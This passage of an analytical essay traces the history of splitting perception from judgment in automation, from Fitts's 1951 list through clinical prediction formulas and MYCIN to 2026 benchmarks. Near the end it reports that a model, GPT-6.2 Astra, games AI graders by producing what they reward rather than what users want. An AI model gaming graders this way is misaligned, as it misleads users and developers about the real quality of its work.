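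### Fitts's list

In 1951 ten psychologists wrote a research plan for American air traffic control, which had to decide how much of its work to automate. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), compared the abilities of people and machines. Engineers still cite its list of 11 abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. In shortened form, it runs:

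| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, with great and steady force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
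| Judgment | |

The report put both perception and judgment in the human column. It noted that the eye can detect a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. Its example of pattern perception was recognising your own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Engineers had built nothing as versatile as human pattern perception.

Fitts and his co-authors explained judgment mostly as a kind of memory. An experienced controller facing a new emergency can recall similar ones and work out what to do, and no machine of the time could search its memory that way. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would do later, but many engineers treated the list as permanent. Critics such as Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, attacked the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses".

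De Winter and Dodou defend the list because its underlying rule, to automate a task once machines do it better, has lasted. That rule can't be used to predict which tasks will stay with people.

### Experts observe and formulas conclude

Three years later, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas matched or beat the experts almost every time. For a fair comparison, Meehl mainly required that both use the same information. A formula also had to be tested on new cases, because almost any formula can be made to fit the cases used to build it.

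Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a typical result from Pennsylvania's parole system. An interviewer rated each prisoner's risk of future crime, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22. The formula still predicted poorly, explaining only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes, but the interviewers' ratings explained less than half a percent.

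By 1986 Meehl had counted about 90 studies comparing experts with formulas, and barely half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in favour of the expert. The exceptions that Dawes and colleagues found were mostly medical. In those, the doctors had examined the patients while the formula used only coded data, so the doctors may have done better because they saw something that was not in the data.

Dawes (1979) wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". He therefore thought a formula should do the integrating, which means combining several pieces of evidence into one conclusion.

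His most surprising evidence was that a formula could predict better than people even when its weights were random. In one study, 80 students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Researchers then built a formula to imitate how each student weighed the measures, and these formulas averaged 0.50, presumably because a formula applies the same weights every time. Formulas with random weights reached 0.51, as long as each measure counted in the right direction, and a formula that weighted all ten equally reached 0.60. The students' sense of how much each measure mattered had added nothing. People contributed by knowing which measures to use and whether each one predicted higher or lower grades.

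Few organisations acted on this. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula in admissions, and all four used it only to screen applicants before people made the final choice. Four decades later, *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) reported that employers and schools still seldom used formulas, although the evidence for them had held up.

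### Nine features of a biopsy

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn separated observing from concluding more cleanly than most. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. They scored each biopsy on nine features they considered relevant to the disease's severity, then gave an overall severity rating. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the feature scores and the overall ratings with how long each patient had lived.

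According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some correlated slightly in the wrong direction. Einhorn then used a statistical method to find the weights for the nine feature scores that best predicted survival. This formula predicted survival when tested on other cases, though Dawes and colleagues call the relationship modest. The pathologists had therefore already recorded the useful information in their own notes, but lost it when they combined the features into a single rating.

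An invented example with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose feature A shortens a patient's life by 10 months for every point, while feature B looks alarming under the microscope but has no effect:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Pathologist's overall rating | Formula: 48 − 10 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 3 | 0 | Mild | 18 months |
| Second patient | 0 | 3 | Severe | 48 months |

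The pathologist has scored both features perfectly but lets the striking one dominate the overall rating, so the patient who will die sooner is rated healthier. Fitting a formula to real survival records can reveal that the striking feature doesn't matter, but a pathologist who rarely learns how long patients lived has little chance of discovering this.

The study is slightly unfair to the pathologists, because they were asked to rate how advanced the disease looked rather than predict how long the patient would live, while the formula's weights were chosen to predict survival. Still, severity ratings for a fatal disease should be related to how soon it kills, and these ratings were almost unrelated to it.

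If "the spot is probably cancer" counts as judgment, Einhorn's result is the reverse of premise 3, the claim that machines perceive better than they judge. A computer in 1972 couldn't have scored any feature on those slides, but it drew a better conclusion from the scores than the people who had made them. Still, perception and judgment were never perfectly separate. Dawes and colleagues point out that nearly every input to such a formula involves some human interpretation, and that it is often unclear where recording a feature stops and combining evidence starts.

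### Doctors as the program's eyes

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues brought the same arrangement to hospital wards in Leeds with a program they built to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor took the patient's history, examined the abdomen and filled in a form. An assistant typed the answers into a computer, which used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses.

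Bayes' rule combines how common a disease is with how often each finding occurs in patients who have it. Among 304 patients in a test that ran through most of 1971, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had pain with no serious cause. If 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second had a certain kind of tenderness, that would be 51 patients with appendicitis and about 15 with no serious cause. A patient with this tenderness would then have roughly a 77 percent chance of appendicitis, if those were the only two possible diagnoses. The program made the same kind of calculation with every finding on the form.

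The program gave the right diagnosis for 91.8 percent of the 304 patients, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each one. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognised 75. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six of the patients with no serious disease, compared with 27 for the doctors. The doctors had an advantage, because the senior ones often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program depended completely on the doctors' observations, and the team counted two cases as failures of the program because the doctors couldn't agree on what to enter.

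Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes a further experiment that helps explain the difference. De Dombal's team replaced the frequencies from real patients with doctors' estimates of how common each finding was in each disease, and the program performed significantly worse. As in the study of students' grades, the experts knew what to look for but misjudged how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

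A larger trial followed in the 1980s. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared periods before and after eight centres introduced the program, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. According to Hasman, accuracy rose from 45 to 65 percent and the rate of unnecessary operations halved. The program may not account for all of the improvement, since filling in the structured form seems to have improved doctors' diagnoses by itself.

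Even so, few hospitals used it regularly. Hasman thinks the main problem was time. A case took five minutes on a desktop computer, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. The program also covered only one complaint, and attempts to cover more made it less accurate. Doctors at other hospitals understood some of the terms on the form differently. And doctors tend not to consult a program when they feel sure. In a study of fractures that Hasman cites, junior doctors were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60 percent of the time.

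### Choosing antibiotics at Stanford

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for serious infections as well as diagnosing them. It asked a doctor questions about the patient and used about 500 rules to identify the likely bacteria and choose drugs. *Details of the Consultation System* quotes a rule for an unidentified organism that is rod-shaped, grows in air and stains "gram-negative" in a standard laboratory test. The rule assigns a strength of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the conclusion that the organism belongs to a family of gut bacteria. A person had to identify the colour and shape under a microscope.

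*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program MYCIN with five specialists on Stanford's faculty, two other doctors and a medical student, who all prescribed treatment from summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside experts rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five specialists and 30 percent for the student.

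Later accounts sometimes misdescribe this result. *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board* (Hamamoto, Koyama and colleagues, 2022) calls it a diagnostic accuracy of about 65 percent, but the figure measures how often experts approved of a choice of drugs. In one case the raters split evenly over whether penicillin alone was enough or the patient also needed another drug until a laboratory had identified the bacteria. They disagreed partly about how much extra risk from a drug is worth accepting to avoid missing an infection, which is a judgment by any definition. With only ten cases, the test can't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who received only two fewer approvals out of 80. It does show that in 1979 a program could choose treatments about as well as specialists if people made the observations for it.

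According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, doctors never used MYCIN routinely, although it could explain its reasoning. Hamamoto and colleagues blame slow computers, the lack of suitable laws and ethical rules, and the labour of turning experts' vague language into precise rules.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. People find this surprising because the tests feel hard and seeing feels effortless.

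Moravec's explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that they do it without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, which makes their performance fairly easy for a machine to match. He expected computers to catch up in perception as they became more powerful.

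MYCIN fits the paradox well, since it could pick an antibiotic but couldn't have told a rod-shaped bacterium from a round one. Fitts's list fits only in part. It was right for decades that machines were worse than people at perceiving patterns, but it also listed judgment as a human strength, and within thirty years programs were doing some of the work that doctors called judgment.

The paradox can also make reasoning look easier than it was. The programs of the 1970s reasoned well only because people had already reduced a patient's complicated condition to a short list of standard terms. The programs could do very little outside one narrow complaint.

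### Cheap perception after 2012

Researchers had tried to automate perception all along. Ng (2023), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection and Diagnosis in Pediatric Radiology*, dates the first work on computer reading of medical scans to 1955. Early systems followed rules that people had written, but nobody can write down how they recognise a face or a tumour, so the rules were always incomplete.

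Deep learning avoided the problem because a neural network learns from labelled images, so nobody has to describe what a tumour looks like. A deep-learning system won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Hamamoto and colleagues recount that by 2015 a Microsoft system made fewer errors in the same contest than people did. Ng reports a review in which deep-learning systems found 87.0 percent of the disease on medical scans and expert readers found 86.4 percent, though weak methods in many such studies make the figures less reliable than they look.

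Once machines could easily do recognition, people began to describe the human contribution as whatever came after it. Most of the frameworks used today date from these years, including the economists' model, in which prediction is cheap and judgment is valuable, and Narayanan's 2019 talk.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten.

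Ten years later, radiologists show no sign of disappearing. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists that year than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

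He has a case on images alone, because within his five years software was reading scans about as well as specialists for some narrow tasks. His mistake was to conclude that radiologists would no longer be needed once software could do the reading. The numbers are not evidence that radiologists kept their jobs because their real work is judgment. If software doubles how fast a radiologist reads and hospitals order twice as many scans, they will need the same number of radiologists even if radiologists do nothing but read.

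### Language models and the work called judgment

Essay grading was one of Narayanan's examples of automated judgment. Programs had graded essays since the 1960s, but mainly by features they could count, such as length and vocabulary, so a fluent essay with an absurd argument could do well. A language model can apply a teacher's written marking scheme to the argument itself and give reasons for the grade. Teachers may still disagree with the grade, as they do with each other's.

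Legal analysis and planning have followed, as GPT-5's handling of the federal judges' accident case and the US Air Force's planning exercises showed.

Some of these systems have brought back the arrangement of the 1970s, in which people made the observations and a program drew the conclusion. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works from people's written observations, just as de Dombal's program worked from a surgeon's form. In breast screening, the software still does the observing. Because both arrangements are now in use, "machines perceive and people judge" no longer describes common practice well.

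### Whether judgment is whatever machines can't do yet

Put side by side, the periods look like this:

| Period | What machines did | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Calculation and routine work | Perceiving patterns, and judgment |
| 1954 to the 1980s | Combining evidence into a conclusion, mostly in research | Observing, and deciding whether to accept the conclusion |
| 2010s | Recognising things in images and sound | Deciding what they mean and what to do |
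| 2020s | Drafting grades, legal decisions and plans as well | Setting aims, approving the result and answering for it |

On a cynical reading, "judgment" has only ever meant the part of the work that machines can't do yet. Computer scientists have a similar joke about intelligence, usually credited to Larry Tesler. Fitts and his co-authors came close to this definition when they wrote that, to the extent that engineers fail to reduce the work to set procedures, "we need people around who can make judgments". Diagnosis fits this reading. Meehl's opponents defended it as clinical judgment, but by 2019 economists were calling it prediction and using "judgment" for something else.

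If this reading is right, premise 3, which says that scaling will not make machines judge as well as they perceive, is doubtful. Several confident accounts of what machines lacked were accurate when written but out of date a few decades later. Four periods are not many to generalise from, and the pattern could stop, but they are a reason to distrust any forecast based only on what current machines do badly.

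The cynical reading doesn't fit the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, when formulas could already draw better conclusions than experts in many fields, but experts kept making the decisions. A hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious mistakes, although Dawes notes that nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. Judgment then included a great deal that machines could do but people would not hand over. Part of the reason was practical, since somebody had to examine the patient anyway and it was natural for that person to make the decision.

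People have kept two parts of judgment throughout, deciding what matters and answering for the result, and that is the better argument against the cynical reading. A 1974 dispute in Denver, which Dawes recounts, shows how the first part can be separated from the rest. The police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups said it would cause terrible injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers which effects they cared about. The answers were stopping an attacker, seriously injuring the person hit, and endangering bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, and a formula combined the ratings. The bullet with the best combined rating stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people,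 and the city council accepted it.

Measuring bullets could not have shown that bystanders matter. But the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each effect should count, so the researchers suggested equal weights as a default for this hardest question of value. The default worked partly because the council happened to have a bullet that was better than the old one on every count. If bullets that were better at stopping an attacker had always been more dangerous to bystanders, equal weights would have set an acceptable level of danger that nobody had argued for.

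MYCIN complicates the claim that values stayed with people. Its choice of drugs balanced the danger of missing an infection against the side effects of treating too much. The doctors who helped write its rules had set that balance in advance, so the values came from them rather than from the doctor treating the patient. The same is true of thresholds in today's screening software. A language model, by contrast, can weigh the two dangers in a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

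Who is responsible for a decision has changed less than anything else. De Dombal's team compared their program to a stethoscope and left treatment entirely to the clinician, and Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications of MYCIN among the questions they had not answered. Machines' abilities changed enormously between Fitts's report and today's language models, but the person who signs a prescription or a judgment remained answerable for it. This suggests that responsibility never depended on who was better at the task, which supports premise 4, that people should keep judgment because someone must answer for it, but not premise 3.

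People can answer for a decision without making it by intuition. In 1970 Dawes proposed that the University of Oregon use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among its departments, and his committee told him that "you can't systemize human judgment". The committee adopted such a system six months later, because its members had realised that they couldn't defend the cuts to their colleagues on intuition alone.

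## Seeing and judging in current models

Premise 3 is partly a forecast about scaling, which the record since 1951 gives reason to doubt, and partly a claim that machines now perceive better than they judge. Multimodal models can attempt both kinds of task, but it isn't obvious where seeing stops and judging starts inside them, which raises doubt about the claim itself.

### The same boundary in people

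Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether people have a boundary between seeing and judging. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both with a ruler. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), took this as evidence that perception is largely independent of belief. On his account, the visual system produces a result from its own limited information, whatever else the person knows.

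In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) defended a strong version of this view against experiments that seemed to refute it. In one, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper than people without one did. But the wearers may have guessed what the backpack was for. When other researchers told wearers it held equipment for measuring their muscles, the effect disappeared. Firestone and Scholl objected that researchers often measure what people conclude about a scene and then report a change in what people see.

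In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Ned Block (2023) puts the boundary elsewhere. He argues that perception represents things in a picture-like way, without concepts, while thought can use concepts. Thinking can therefore influence seeing without the two becoming the same.

Andy Clark's *Whatever Next?* (2013) presents an opposing view in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the prediction where it fails. On this view, expectation is part of seeing from the start. For example, a photograph of black and white blotches can look meaningless until someone mentions a Dalmatian, after which most people see the dog. Fodor's defenders can reply that the hint only tells people where to look. The dispute is still open, but the illusion suggests testing whether a machine's report changes when it has the right answer.

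### Two ways to build a system

A detector connected to a separate program has the kind of boundary Fodor described, because engineers put it there. One program marks a mammogram, and another reads the marks and recommends a next step. The second program can't change what the first one finds. If the system makes a mistake, an engineer can check the marks to work out which program failed.

A multimodal model has no such list of marks in the middle. Typically, a network called an encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. These numbers enter a language model along with the words of the question, and many layers mix the two before the model produces an answer. Some developers train the encoder and the language model separately and then join them. In these models, the encoder usually finishes before the question can affect it, so part of the boundary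 between perception and judgment survives. Other developers train a single network on text and images together, and it may have no stage at which seeing is complete and reasoning hasn't begun.

The boundary is therefore real in some systems and doubtful in others, depending on how engineers built them.

### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested how models answer questions about pictures that contradict common knowledge. They changed one detail in images of familiar things, so that dogs had five legs, birds had three legs and the Adidas logo had four stripes instead of three. They asked five leading models of the time neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

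All five models gave the right count for every unaltered image. On the altered images, they were right 17 percent of the time on average, and only 2 percent of the time for animals. About three-quarters of their answers were the correct count for the unaltered version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

The models seem to have recognised a dog and reported how many legs dogs normally have. Poor counting can't explain their answers, because it would have produced all sorts of errors. Neither telling the models to rely only on the image nor showing them examples of five-legged pumas helped much. Removing the background, which gave clues about what the image showed, raised average accuracy to 38 percent.

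The test also included the Müller-Lyer illusion and five others. Half the drawings were the classic versions, and the researchers altered the other half so that the textbook answer was wrong. The models got about 78 percent of the classic drawings right and 24 percent of the altered ones, often giving the textbook answer where it was false. People, by contrast, still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even when they know the lines are equal.

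But a person can say "they look unequal, though I know they aren't", while these models gave only a final answer. The answer alone doesn't show whether the seeing or the concluding went wrong, which is also Firestone and Scholl's complaint about experiments on people. Vo and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the leg count directly from the encoder's numbers, and it was right 95 percent of the time. They concluded that the encoder had captured the extra leg and that the language model's learned associations may have overridden this information.

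Another possible reading is that weak perception is part of the problem, and the model relies on a strong expectation that dogs have four legs. If a model sees five legs and its eyesight is right 95 percent of the time, that evidence favours five by about 20 to 1. But if only one dog photograph in 10,000 shows a fifth leg, Bayes' rule still puts the odds at about 500 to 1 against it, so the model would be right to answer "four". People have much better evidence because they can plainly see five legs.

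In two families of downloadable models, Vo and colleagues found that larger versions gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones. Two models that developers trained specifically to count averaged 36 percent, better than the five leading models. *CounterCount* (2026) examined the same bias a year later. All of this work predates the models of autumn 2026, which read images much better, so we can infer little from these figures about how often a current model would miss the fifth leg.

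The experiment still matters for premise 1, the claim that a perceptual output reports what is there. A multimodal model can present an expectation as an observation. People often examine an image to find out whether a case is unusual, and expectations are least reliable when it is.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models neither perceive nor judge. They say that even a model that accepts images receives processed numbers instead of exploring the world with a body. If they are right, premise 3 compares two things that machines don't do. But a hospital choosing software mainly needs to know how often the software's output is correct, and tests can measure that without settling what perception is.

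### Vision that small children have

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual questions that require very little language or knowledge. The tasks include following one line through a tangle, finding the piece that fits a gap and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2.

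The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below typical six-year-olds. Yet the same model scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a college-level exam with questions about images. This is close to Moravec's paradox, though exam scores can exaggerate how well a model sees. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9 percent on MMMU without the images.

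One explanation for the models' failures is that they turn shapes into words, whereas a person can compare two outlines directly. Gemini 3 Pro described one puzzle piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", then chose the wrong one because the descriptions left out the exact contour. When tracing a line through a tangle, it wrote out the route step by step and switched to another line at a crossing.

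Chen and colleagues had three image generators draw their answers to mazes, and none solved a single one. This suggests that the trouble goes beyond language, since a model that could draw its answer should do much better if words were the only obstacle. The comparison isn't clean, because the generators are different models from the ones that answered in words.

By June 2026, Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, had scored 68.5 percent, according to LLM Stats. That is 19 points above January's best result but still far below adults' scores. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

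Scores on other visual tests are rising quickly. ScreenSpot-Pro measures whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot of complicated software. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 76.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent two months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84. Professional charts remain harder for models, with a best score of 71.6 percent on a chart-reading test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

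Seeing and reasoning also seem to be partly separate abilities in these models, even when one network does both. On a general index that OpenAI listed, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2. But in Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*, a comparison of vision skills, Astra scored 82.1 percent on finding objects in images and Fable scored 61.4 percent. This suggests that developers can improve one ability more than the other. Distinguishing perception from reasoning can therefore be useful even if no engineer could point to a boundary between them in the network.

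More scale probably won't make perception perfect at a reasonable price. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that good accuracy in computer vision can be fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A company will therefore often save money by automating the easy images and paying people to look at the rest. People then do some of the perceiving for reasons unrelated to their judgment.

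### Games without instructions

Reasoning has improved even faster than basic vision, but frontier models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

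In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, so models from more than one company have scored above 99 percent.

The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between steps. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, the system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories for later use. The difference matters most when the model reasons briefly. At its "low" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with notes alone and 98 percent with the adapted setup. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but the adapted setup is closer to how people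 play, since they don't forget their reasoning after each move.

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the adapted setup. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might need a lot of trial and error to solve a game. The model wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models don't track causal structure.

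Playing these games takes some perception, but the display is a coarse grid of coloured squares, which a program can give to a model as numbers, and players don't have to trace a thin curve through a tangle. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can handle an open-ended problem.

Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, so it is fairer to compare each score with people's. By that measure, the best models have caught up with people on unfamiliar games, but the BabyVision results through June put them well below adults at seeing. Premise 3 would lead us to expect the opposite.

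### Choosing which research to do

A defender of premise 3 could answer that these games test reasoning, whereas judgment involves deciding what matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing judgment by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and experts' opinions serve as the correct answers. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

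With so few pairs, even 60 percent is weak evidence of any skill. That is about 55 correct choices, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many about 4 percent of the time. Since this was the best result among several models, luck is a serious possibility.

In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Astra also reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 that month. Its below-chance score could be bad luck, or the model could be selecting for some quality that the experts dislike. If it did so consistently, doing the opposite of what it recommended would work better than following it.

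The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar weakness in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he attributes "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" to GPT-6.2 Astra because it solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. He also reports that it leads on TasteVal, another test of research taste, which would count against the results from TASTE. But he doubts that TasteVal measures taste, and mentions that some answers may have leaked to the model.

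In forecasting, by contrast, professionals and the best bots were statistically tied in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026, and the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

Good forecasting requires weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence, which most people would call judgment, though economists would call it prediction. The bots' results don't directly refute Narayanan's 2019 scepticism about predicting social outcomes, because he was talking mostly about the future of individual people, which may be harder to predict than elections or interest rates.

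| Test | Type of task | People | Models earlier | Models later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Basic perception | 94.1 percent | 49.7 percent (January 2026) | 68.5 percent (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Reasoning in unfamiliar games | Can solve every game | Under 1 percent (March 2026) | 70.3 percent (November 2026) |
| Forecasting | Weighing evidence about the future | Professionals set the standard | 20 points behind (spring 2025) | 0.26 points behind (summer 2026) |
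| TASTE | Choosing between research proposals | 77 percent (estimate) | 60 percent (August 2026) | Near or below chance (November 2026) |

Of the three tests that go beyond perception, two show models at or near human level and the third shows no clear skill. These results do not fit well with the claim that machines perceive better than they judge. The line between perception and judgment also cannot explain why models perform differently at forecasting and at choosing research proposals, since both require judgment.

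### Cheap answers and expensive ones

A rival explanation is that machines get good at a task when its answers are easy to check, whether we call the task perception or judgment. Narayanan suggested something similar in his 2026 keynote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but expected its "best performance in verifiable domains" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

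Cheap checking matters because developers train reasoning by having a model attempt a problem many times, checking each answer with a program, and strengthening whatever led to the right ones. A program can check a million sums for very little money. If an expert needs an hour to compare two research proposals, a million comparisons would take 500 experts about a year of full-time work, and the experts would disagree about many of them. Developers also need checks to tell whether a change to a model has helped.

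OpenAI's results for two of its models, released two months apart, are consistent with this:

| What the model does | How someone checks it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right spot in a screenshot | Compare with the known location | 76.9 percent | 92.7 percent |
| Transcribes printed music | Compare with the correct notes | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Solves research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Compare with the known answer | 83.0 percent | 97.6 percent |
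| Plays unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, standard setup) | See whether it completes the level | 7.8 percent | 62.7 percent |
| Answers health professionals' questions (HealthBench Professional) | Another language model grades the answer | 60.5 percent | 63.4 percent |

Perception and reasoning both improved a lot where a computer could check the answer exactly. The health answers, which a grader has to judge, improved by only 3 points. But that is just one row of the table, 3 points may be a large gain on that test, and nobody knows what the best possible doctor would score.

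Many results fit both explanations, so the most useful cases are those where the two predict different results. If premise 3 is right, models should be weak at judgment tasks even when the answers are easy to check. But software did better than officers at drafting workable battle plans in the US Air Force's DASH 3, and GPT-5 did better than federal judges at applying the law to agreed facts. Forecasting is another judgment task with answers that developers can check easily. A forecaster may wait months for an outcome, but a developer with an archive of old questions can check thousands of forecasts in an afternoon, provided the model hasn't already seen the outcomes.

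The other useful group is perception tasks whose right answers are hard to obtain, and there is less evidence about them. Only specialists can supply the right answers for very difficult scans, and in 2025 general-purpose models were far behind radiologists on those. It would be harder still to train software to distinguish a tumour that will kill a woman from one that will never harm her, because doctors usually treat the tumours they find and nobody learns what most of them would have done untreated.

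Novelty is another possible explanation, because models learn from existing material and might fail on anything new. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, listed solving genuinely new problems among people's lasting advantages. Its main example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which frontier models had scored under 5 percent when it came out in 2025. By that July, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent, according to ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 then gave models games they had never seen, and they mastered them within months. Margondai and colleagues also wrote that AI was overtaking experts on "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks, and that description has held up better than their list of human advantages.

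A check that is easy to run can still be inaccurate. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers use a language model to grade legal advice, training will produce more of whatever that grader scores highly. Scores will rise whether the advice gets better or only gets longer and more confident.

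### Evidence that would count against it

The five-legged dogs are difficult for this explanation, because anyone can count to five, yet the models were almost always wrong. Models also did badly on BabyVision's questions, which have definite answers too. A defender can reasonably reply that developers had rarely trained models on such pictures, and that the two models trained to count did better. But this reply changes the claim, because ability would then depend on whether developers have used easy checks in training, as well as on whether such checks exist.

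The revised claim should predict how fast models improve once developers work on a task. BabyVision's questions about counting the blocks in a pile are a good test. In January, no leading commercial model got more than 20.5 percent of them right. A program can draw endless piles and record the number of blocks in each, so training examples are easy to produce. If developers train models on millions of these piles and the models still can't count blocks in new pictures, then having answers that are easy to check isn't enough for models to learn a task, and perception has some further difficulty of its own.

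Rapid progress on TASTE without an easier way to check research proposals would also count against the explanation, because it would suggest that skills from mathematics and games carry over to choosing research. So far they don't seem to, since models got much better at games between August and November but no better at TASTE. However, three models and 92 pairs are too few to rule out that these skills will carry over later.

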